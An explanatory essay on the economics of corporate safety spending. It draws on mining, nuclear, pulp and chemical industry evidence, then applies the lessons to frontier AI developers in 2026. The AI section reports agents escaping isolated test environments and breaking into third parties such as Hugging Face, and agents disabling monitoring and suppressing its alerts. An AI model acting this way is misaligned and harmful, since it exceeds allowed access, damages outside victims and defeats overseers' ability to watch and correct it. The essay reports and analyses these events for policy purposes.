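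In the coal mines, the effect of a mine's own fatal accident began to fade after two years and disappeared after about five. A minor accident cut the chance of a fatal one by 7%, but only for a year. Airlines show a similar pattern. Haunschild and Sullivan's model fit best when it counted only the previous three years and weighted events from the most recent year three times as heavily as those from the earliest.

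Staff turnover may explain part of this. Madsen notes that 37% of mine employees leave each year. If every worker were equally likely to leave, only about 10% of those employed at the time of an accident would remain after five years. The true share is probably higher, because new hires tend to leave soonest.

Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) that firms swing between safety and other goals, such as efficiency or new products. A serious error pulls managers toward safety. As the effect weakens, the other goals return and lead to the next error. They developed the idea from the losses of NASA's space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and tested it on 146 drug companies, a third of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004.

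In Avnet's *Never Again*, Polidoro says the drug companies applied for fewer patents and did more drug testing after an error. The shift weakened over time. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, Polidoro thinks the press and the public move on, and a company that avoids another failure at first gains a false sense of security. New products and cost cuts then seem more urgent.

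Such an oscillation would be dangerous for a plant whose disasters are rare. A drug company may have another error within a few years to remind it, but the hypothetical plant that spends $6.9 million a year on safety averages 200 years between disasters.

### New knowledge or more spending

Accidents may fall after a disaster because firms learned new ways to prevent them, or because they spent more on precautions they already knew how to take. These two responses affect a safety budget differently.

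Suppose an accident elsewhere reveals a cheap technique that halves the invented plant's chance of disaster at every level of spending. If the owner bears the full $10 billion cost of a disaster, the best level of safety spending falls from $23.0 million to $16.1 million a year, and the chance of disaster stays at 0.1%.

If the accident teaches no new technique but corrects managers who had believed the risk was half its true size, spending rises from $16.1 million to $23.0 million, and the chance of disaster falls from 0.2% to 0.1%. The exact offset in the first case comes from the assumed curve, but learning a new technique can generally lower spending, while correcting an underestimate of the risk raises it.

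Coal mines near a disaster look more like the second case. In the second year after the disaster, they produced 11% less coal per hour of work, and the number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41%. Federal inspectors did not visit these mines more often, so more frequent inspections don't explain the change. Gowrisankaran and colleagues suggest that mine owners expected a future accident to cost them more, perhaps because courts would be more likely to find them negligent. Falls in the share prices of similar companies could have a comparable effect in other industries.

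They put the cost of the lost output at 2.5 times the value of the injuries and deaths avoided, valuing each death at $6.5 million. The ratio falls to about 1.3 at the $13.7 million that the Department of Transportation used in 2024. But part of that difference is inflation, and miners' wages would also have risen since, which pushes the ratio back up.

### Safety displays in reactor control rooms

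The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed both what reactor owners knew and what regulators demanded. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned outages fell at American reactors afterward. Most of these outages begin with a sudden reactor shutdown that strains the equipment, so having fewer of them also lowers the risk of a serious accident. But *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent rise in the intensity of regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utilities also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations then, so the fall in outages can't be credited to learning alone.

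After the accident, the NRC ordered plants to install control room displays, which cost from under $1 million to $20 million. Plants installed them at different times. In work that led to *Risk and reactor safety systems adoption* (1989), Dubin and Rothwell found that owners installed them sooner if their plants had more equipment failures and operating errors that caused shutdowns of over 72 hours.

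Dubin and Rothwell take this as support for their view that owners install safety systems sooner when an accident is more likely. On this reading, owners learned about the risk from their own plants' failures and acted on it.

Regulators could have produced the same pattern, because the NRC planned a separate schedule for each plant that took account of the work needed there. NRC staff had strong reason to press hardest on plants with long shutdowns, and the owners of those plants may have been more anxious to please the agency.

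Owners may also have wanted to avoid ordinary shutdowns. On Dubin and Rothwell's assumptions about the price of power, replacing an 850-megawatt reactor's output for 72 hours costs about $4.3 million. If customers paid 80% of that, the owner would still lose about $860,000 each time. Since the mid-1970s, operator errors had forced more than 700 shutdowns at American reactors. An owner whose operators often made such errors had a good reason to buy a better display, even apart from the risk of a meltdown. Shutdowns caused by broken equipment would not have given owners the same reason, because a display does little to prevent them.

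The schedules the NRC agreed with each plant could help separate these explanations. If troubled plants had earlier dates and merely met them, regulators probably caused the difference. If they had the same dates as other plants but installed the displays well before those dates, the owners' own reasons would be the better explanation.

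## Why some firms do more than the law requires

Some firms exceed legal requirements, such as a reactor owner that installs a new display long before the deadline or a paper mill that discharges a third of the pollution its permit allows. In the simple model, a firm goes beyond a legal minimum only if its private optimum is higher. Most explanations of extra effort therefore involve losses or savings that an outsider might overlook, such as angry neighbors, the threat of a stricter law or a cheaper process. Some managers may also care about safety even when it isn't profitable.

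### Staying well inside the limit

A firm may aim below a limit to avoid breaking it by accident. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, compare this to driving 5 mph under the speed limit on a road with plenty of police. They studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. At the nine mills where they could compare discharges with permits, organic pollution averaged 38% of the legal limit and suspended solids 36%.

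Caution alone could produce a gap that large. Suppose a mill's daily discharge follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the limit. To exceed the limit on only one day in 1,000, the mill has to average

100% − 3.09 × 20% ≈ 38% of the limit.

The 20% is chosen to match the observed average, but it shows that a mill can look generous when it is only trying to obey the law. If caution explained everything, firms would leave wide margins where output is hard to control and violations are expensive, and would spend nothing on matters the law ignores.

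### Neighbors, customers and activists

The mills spent money on things the law did not require. One installed a $13 million odor control system, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. One mill manager said they wanted people to know they were there, but not because of the smell.

Mill managers described doing more than the law requires as keeping their "social license", meaning the community's acceptance of the mill. Losing that acceptance can be expensive. One mill with poor local relations met so much opposition to a new waste site that it faced having to barge its waste to a distant one.

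Customers can add to the pressure. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace organized a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper, and some buyers then demanded chlorine-free pulp from Canadian mills. British Columbia had also ordered its mills to eliminate chlorinated organic discharges by the end of 2002. The highest discharge among the province's mills fell from 6.0 kilograms per ton of pulp in 1991 to 0.72 in 1998. This was a much larger drop than in the United States, which had no such rule and fewer mills exporting to Europe. The comparison can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of customer demand.

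Neighbors react to what they can see and smell. At one mill beside a busy highway, the main worry was a plume of steam that was 99.5% water. Neighbors can't see or smell corrosion inside a pipe before the pipe fails, so a firm that spends to please them may do little to prevent a disaster. They also need to know which firm is responsible before they can put pressure on it. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) examines trucking, where few people living beside a highway could say which company's exhaust they are breathing.

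### Heading off a stricter law

Firms may also improve safety voluntarily so that nobody campaigns for a stricter law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this in 2000. Suppose a stricter law would spare a plant's neighbors $5 million of harm, and campaigning for it would cost them $2 million. If the plant does nothing, they campaign. If it voluntarily prevents a little more than $3 million of the harm, the law would spare them less than $2 million more, so a campaign would cost more than it gained. The neighbors end up about as well off as if they had campaigned and won, and the plant avoids the rest of the law's requirements.

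If firms do more than the law requires in order to prevent stricter regulation, they will do just enough to prevent it, and less if the threat fades. Maxwell and his colleagues found that toxic releases fell more in American states where membership of conservation groups was higher. They took higher membership as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. Those states may also have had more demanding neighbors and customers, so the result fits the social license explanation too.

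### A shared reputation

After the Exxon Valdez spill, an executive at Amoco complained that the public had painted his company "with the same brush" as Exxon. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King measured how one firm's accident affected other firms' share prices, using 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and 735 firms with chemical operations. Before the Bhopal disaster, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% within five trading days. Between Bhopal and the start of the industry's joint safety program, Responsible Care, the drop was about 1.1%. After the program began, it was negligible.

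These losses give firms a reason to improve safety together, but also a reason to cheat. In the section on share prices, an explosion at one of ten $50 billion companies costs that company $650 million and each of its nine rivals $250 million. Suppose a safety code costs each company $5 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of an explosion from 1.0% to 0.8%.

- A company that adopts the code alone saves $1.3 million a year in expected losses, so it loses money.
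- If all ten adopt it, each saves another $4.5 million from fewer explosions at its rivals and comes out $0.8 million ahead.
- A company that quietly ignores the code while the others obey gains a further $3.7 million a year.

Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations have environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. This suggests that firms accept a joint code when their shared reputation is already bad.

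After Responsible Care began, share losses shrank for accidents at member firms, and nonmembers' shares benefited as much as members' did. Barnett and King think members had become better at informing the public about risks and accidents. If that fully explains the smaller losses, the program reduced what accidents cost the industry but not how often they happened, which would weaken each firm's reason to prevent them.

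### Savings and convictions

Doing more than the law requires can increase profits. At certain pulp mills, using oxygen to remove more of the unwanted material from the wood before bleaching was profitable and cut pollution. Firms have reason to take such measures without outside pressure and to continue them after any pressure ends.

Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, tested whether managers' attitudes matter by sorting the same mills into five management types, from "environmental laggards" to "true believers". They did this before analyzing the pollution data so that the results could not influence the sorting. Regulation did not explain the remaining differences between mills, because mills within one state or province differed as much as mills in different countries. The three mills with the least organic pollution discharged 23%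 as much as the three with the most. Kagan and colleagues conclude that management style was part of the reason for the differences.

But the more committed managers in 1998–99 tended to work for companies that had been more profitable in the early 1990s (a correlation of 0.62), so earlier profits may have made some companies more committed. Fourteen mills are too few to separate the effect of commitment from that of profitability.

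### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The program required every member to accept six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as process safety and pollution prevention.

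The codes set out practices for firms to follow but not results to achieve, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each year, chief executives signed an assessment that their own company had written, and a decade after the program began, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply. In 1992, an advocacy group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their policies, which members were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question.

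In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) discusses three ways an industry self-regulation program can fail. Poor performers can join to hide among better ones, members can reduce their efforts once they have the label, and firms outside the program can benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it.

Researchers disagree about whether Responsible Care worked. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) cover pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* and Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014) cover accidents.

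| Study | Years | Outcome | Members compared with similar nonmembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | Improvement in toxic emissions | No faster, possibly slower |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | Toxic emissions | 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | Accidents with a death or at least three people in hospital | 69% fewer |
| Li and colleagues | 1995–2010 | Accidents at work | No significant difference |

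King and Lenox compared the emissions of 3,606 plants, weighted by toxicity, with what they expected from each plant's size and products. Firms that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Members then improved more slowly than other firms, although this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. That comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction.

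The accident study has a harder problem, because member plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. To separate the program's effect from differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed a factor that influenced joining but not accidents. They used the share of a firm's toxic releases that federal law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Firms with a high share had to install pollution controls anyway, so meeting the program's pledge to cut pollution cost them little extra. The method assumes that those controls had no effect on safety. If plants modernized other equipment when they installed the controls, the estimate of the program's effect would include any resulting improvement in safety.

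The resulting estimate is that the program led to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 member plants a year, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The estimate implies that, without the program, member plants would have had accidents at almost four times the rate of nonmembers.

A more serious problem is that the model's estimates of members' accident rate without the program are 4.31% for all accidents but 6.70% for accidents involving process safety or the program's codes. The second group is part of the first, so the two figures can't both be right. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants with similar nonmembers, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30%. This estimate is more believable, though matching can adjust only for measured differences between the plants.

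A program could reduce accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that avoiding accidents lowers a firm's liability and insurance costs, and that workers also want to avoid accidents. But cutting emissions that are already legal often requires expensive equipment and saves the firm little.

Li and colleagues applied a similar model to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the program reduced accidents only in its early years or only among early members, or that other firms caught up. OSHA's 1992 process safety standard for the chemical industry may have helped them do so. Responsible Care may have prevented some accidents in its first decade, but the evidence is weak.

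### Are volunteers safer to begin with?

Responsible Care attracted plants with worse records, but other voluntary schemes attract those with the best records. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs recognize workplaces with good safety systems and low injury rates, and exempt them from routine inspections. OSHA says the average participant has an injury rate about half that of its industry.

Luck alone could make members of a safety scheme look much safer than average. If a thousand identical warehouses average two injuries a year each, and a scheme admits any that have had three or fewer in the past three years, about 150 would qualify. They would have had 59% fewer injuries than average over those years, although they are no safer than the rest. Luck matters less at large plants, but members' low injury rates don't prove that a scheme works if it requires a low rate for entry.

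Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel used a difference-in-differences comparison to study OHSAS 18001, a private safety standard for which outside auditors check compliance. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so part of the gap between certified and uncertified workplaces existed beforehand. After certification, injuries fell by about a fifth relative to the comparison group. Managers may still seek certification when they decide to take safety more seriously, in which case some of the fall would have happened without it.

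### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of Three Mile Island. Its founding chairman explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect each plant every couple of years, and INPO rates what they find. Once a year, it shows the chief executives how the plants compare, so an executive with a bad plant has to face his peers. Insurers also use the ratings to set premiums.

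In a 1994 book about INPO, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The fall in workers' radiation doses and in outages after 1979 doesn't prove he was right, because regulation tightened at the same time. Every American reactor operator belongs to INPO, so there are no American nonmembers to compare them with. INPO's ratings agree with the NRC's reports, but that doesn't show how much INPO's inspections improve a plant.

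Peer pressure alone is not always enough to make a firm run a plant safely. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry group, pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years to run it better, with little success. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the company's management, and the company's chief executive left within months.

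### When voluntary effort becomes expensive

In the ten-company example, a firm that ignores the code gains $3.7 million a year, so obeying it pays only if the expected penalty for cheating exceeds that. Trade associations struggle to impose such a penalty, partly because antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish one another. A board member of the chemical association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

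In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says that effective self-regulation programs rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. They also need impartial checks and a way to change their own rules. For the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the threat comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

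Outside checks probably matter most where the effort being checked doesn't pay for itself. Responsible Care began requiring independent certification in 2005. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents, which firms already had their own reasons to prevent. But they cite evidence that members' pollution, which was mostly a cost to cut, fell afterward.

Rees also thought INPO benefited from having few members and from price regulation, which limited competition among them. Price regulation has since ended for about half of American reactors, and Hausman found no sign that those reactors became less safe. The NRC's presence may therefore matter more than the lack of competition.

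Owners have less reason to voluntarily install equipment that earns them nothing. The nuclear industry opposed the NRC's proposal to require filtered vents, and owners generally did not install them after the NRC dropped the proposal.

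## What would raise safety spending at AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face early versions of most of the pressures on companies that run refineries and reactors. Regulators have begun to ask questions, states have sued, and insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies.

The companies have also had accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By mid-September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also broken into other organizations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The victims were third parties, like the neighbors of a chemical plant.

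### What outsiders know about the spending

No frontier developer is known to publish an audited total for safety spending. Some of the most detailed public figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the prospectus lists about 5,300 employees at the end of September and $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

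Anthropic also said in August that it was moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. On November 30, it said it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Together, these moves involve perhaps 300 people, or 6% of the company, but outsiders don't know how many people did this work before or how many will still be doing it in a year.

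Staff may also be the smaller part of the cost, because safety research uses computing power too. Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, so 1% of its computing spending in those six months was more than $73 million. The share that went to safety teams is not public. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team, which OpenAI had by then closed, never received close to that amount.

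Safety spending is also harder to separate from other spending at an AI developer than at a refinery. Much AI safety work goes into making a model do what its users intend, which is most of what customers pay for.

### Fines and inspections

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI developers so far. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

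The expected fine is much smaller. Suppose the Commission has a one in five chance of learning about a violation and a one in two chance of proving it, and then sets the fine at a quarter of the limit. The expected fine is

1/5 × 1/2 × $300 million = $30 million.

All three inputs are guesses, because the Commission has no record of fines under these powers. Hiring 60 engineers at $500,000 a year each would cost $30 million, so a fine of this size could make a developer hire people. It probably wouldn't make a developer wait six weeks. Six weeks of turnover is about $4.6 billion, and a delay that lost 5% of that would cost $230 million. Even if the fine were the full $1.2 billion, its probability would have to be about 19% before waiting was cheaper.

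Restricting sales would be a larger penalty. If the EU accounted for a fifth of the developer's turnover, a year without EU sales would reduce turnover by $8 billion. But the Commission may find such a severe penalty hard to use, especially when, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes, President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

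The Commission has so far relied mainly on letters. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escaped agents in November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies report incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still has no overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies within weeks. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

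It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers the summer's break-ins. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the European market. On that reading, a developer with careless test procedures breaks no rule until it has an accident, so the law works more like liability than like a safety standard.

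American penalties are smaller. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The hypothetical developer earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

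Congress has not passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports, but one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety rules but thinks divided government makes the timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

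Cal/OSHA's inspections cut injuries even though the penalties were small, so inspections seem to matter more than the size of the fine. None of these AI laws yet provides for routine on-site government inspections of developers. Evidence from air pollution suggests that regulators could also improve enforcement at low cost by steeply raising penalties and scrutiny for developers with unresolved problems, as the EPA does with its high priority violators.

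However, inspectors would have more trouble noticing violations at AI developers. A model's tendency to misbehave is as hard to see as corrosion inside a pipe, and the model may also interfere with the tools used to monitor it. California's attorney general cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would go further. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training or use they considered too dangerous, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The assessments would resemble British safety cases, and developers would have the same reason to underestimate the risk. But they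 would also have a reason to do the assessments carefully, because regulators could stop them from training or using a model.

### Lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. The state claims that OpenAI's testing violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and was a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). In the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Rob Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments", which is also the economists' argument for third-party liability.

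California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking away profits has an advantage over damages because the court doesn't have to measure the harm. But someone has to work out how much a company earned by testing carelessly, which is hard because a test by itself earns nothing.

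The suit also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The total depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta says the break-in was one of 80 known incidents, and 80 violations would cost $200,000. If the court instead counted each of, say, ten million Californians who relied on a misleading promise about safety, the penalty would be $25 billion. A developer can't budget for a range that wide, although a cautious one might plan for the upper end.

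OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That doesn't weaken the case for liability, but a penalty on one company gives its rivals a cost advantage in the race between developers.

Eight other states are suing OpenAI over harm to its own users, especially minors. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe those suits as modeled on New Mexico's consumer protection case against Meta. Parents can also take a child off a chatbot they think is dangerous, but the owners of a hacked server have no such choice, so liability should improve safety more in cases like Hugging Face's.

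The rise in emissions after the *Bestfoods* decision is fairly good evidence that parent-company liability changes spending. But regulators could trace that pollution to a plant, whereas DuPont controlled the information about PFOA and kept polluting.

AI harm looks more like the DuPont case. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but the public learned that OpenAI's agents were behind it only when OpenAI said so. Anthropic found three break-ins by searching 141,000 past test runs, which nobody outside the company could have done. Google disclosed break-ins from May only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. The research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website using tactics that resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently say whose agents they were. A developer that keeps poor logs makes the harm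 it causes harder to trace, and so may pay for less of it.

Meta blamed its incident on a configuration error during testing by a startup. If courts held only the startup liable, developers would have reason to send their riskiest tests to firms with little to lose, as Alberini and Austin's data suggest chemical companies did with dangerous production. If courts could also hold the developer liable, it would have a reason to check the startup's work.

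### Harm larger than any company

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. With the money it had in June, that would come to about $210 billion if it had spent none of it, enough to pay for the Macondo oil spill three times. The largest developers could pay damages on that scale, so the Texas evidence on bonds is of little relevance to them. It may be more relevant to small companies that adapt models other firms have released.

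In the worst cases, the harm could far exceed what a developer's shareholders can lose. Anthropic's prospectus lists designing biological weapons among AI's possible misuses, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November, so its shareholders could lose at most about 8 cents per dollar of harm on that scale. Victims would probably recover much less, because the company's value would collapse and suppliers would also have claims. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

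If a developer believed it had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster, and its shareholders would bear only 8% of the loss, their expected loss would still be $1.3 billion a year. That is probably enough to justify a large safety program, though the expected loss to society would be $16 billion a year. At this scale, safety spending depends as much on whether managers believe the 0.1% estimate as on the limits of the company's assets. Neither liability nor insurance can give a developer a reason to prevent a disaster that would leave nobody alive to claim compensation.

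### Insurance

Insurers are drafting broad exclusions for AI and starting to sell separate AI cover, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its own insurance may not be enough, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

A rich company without insurance pays for its own accidents, so insurance exclusions don't necessarily make developers less careful. For a developer with more than $100 billion in cash, insurance can improve incentives mainly for losses larger than its assets, which insurers are least able to cover.

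Trout proposes a law that would make the few leading developers buy very large amounts of insurance that covers only catastrophes. It would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary, because the developer would still bear the risk. He would prefer a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, and doesn't expect one to appear without a mandate. He argues that a broad mandate with low limits would be worse because it would mostly cover routine losses that markets and lawsuits already discourage.

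The proposal follows the nuclear model closely, and it fits most of the conditions under which he thinks insurance makes firms safer. There would be a few large customers, and the losses would be rare and severe. He also recommends a rule that makes developers pay without proof of fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, also favors strict liability for some catastrophes, so that insurers work on the technology and not on legal defenses. It adds two ways to raise money:

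- Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster happens, could draw on investors with much more capital than insurers have. The buyers would know far less about the risk than the developers do.
- If a disaster bankrupted one developer, the rest of the industry could pay the remainder, much as reactor owners do under Price-Anderson.

Sharing accident costs among AI developers protects victims but can weaken each developer's reason to be careful. If Dubin and Rothwell's simulation of reactor owners is a guide, discounts for safer members would matter more than the size of the payments, so a mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have to rate its members' safety. Reactor owners can let engineers from other utilities inspect their plants because they rarely compete for the same customers. But inspections of AI developers would expose their most valuable secrets to an insurer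 that their rivals partly own.

The amounts are also daunting. If five developers each had to guarantee $200 billion, the $1 trillion total would be about 6% of Cutler and Summers's estimate of the cost of Covid-19.

Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from cyber insurance. Insurers first excluded cyber risks from existing policies and then developed dedicated ones, as the National Law Review expects them to do with AI. But cyber insurers tend to keep the findings about an attack out of written reports. The same practice could do more damage in AI, because developers have had few accidents to learn from and the details of each one are valuable.

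Trout discusses whether insurers can price frontier AI at all. Experience with nuclear power is only limited reassurance, because insurers probably overestimated the risk even of reactors that changed little from year to year. A premium that is too high can still encourage safety if it falls when the developer takes more care, but the insurer then has to know which precautions work.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

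After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both took precautions that cost them money. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. After another incident in September, it stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and later that month halted the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks over the summer. In November, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

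AI developers seem to have learned from each other's accidents faster than the coal mines did. Anthropic announced the results of its search through old test runs nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. But learning from a rival's accident costs little when it means checking logs. Mathur reports that Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, which suggests it had left a lot of ordinary work undone.

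The lessons may fade faster than they did in coal mines, where they lasted about five years. AI developers replace their models within months, so a precaution designed for one model may not suit the next. OpenAI's September incident came two months after the July disclosure.

Customers do not appear to have punished any developer for the incidents. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz says was 45% above the second. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth slowed from roughly 150% to 45% just as the incidents became public. But Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to rivals' better models, complaints about data retention and perhaps the season. He also says Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI, which had the more serious incident. That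 is hard to explain if buyers were leaving unsafe developers, and it fits the finding that markets punish firms lightly for harming strangers.

It is harder to tell whether investors reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day it announced the delay, a gain of roughly $90 billion. But the shares had traded for less than two weeks, too short a time to estimate how they normally move. Nolan also reports that rumors of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend, and investors may have been buying because of them.

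Investors already knew of the danger. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus describes risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), and the company still reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Japanese chemical companies' share prices also did not reflect disclosures of high risk until there was an accident.

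The incidents also may not have caused the November delay. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had other reasons to act, since the newly elected Congress was promising rules and Amodei was asking it for a law that would also bind his competitors. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model predicts that firms will make this kind of voluntary effort when stricter regulation looks likely.

Lawsuits may slow learning from incidents. Bonta's complaint relies partly on problems that OpenAI had reported about its own agents, which may make other developers less willing to report theirs. American law reduces this problem in aviation by barring lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits. The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group set up in October, has asked one of its officials to create a way for AI developers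 to report incidents. It would be worth giving those reports similar protection, while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence.

### Promises

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

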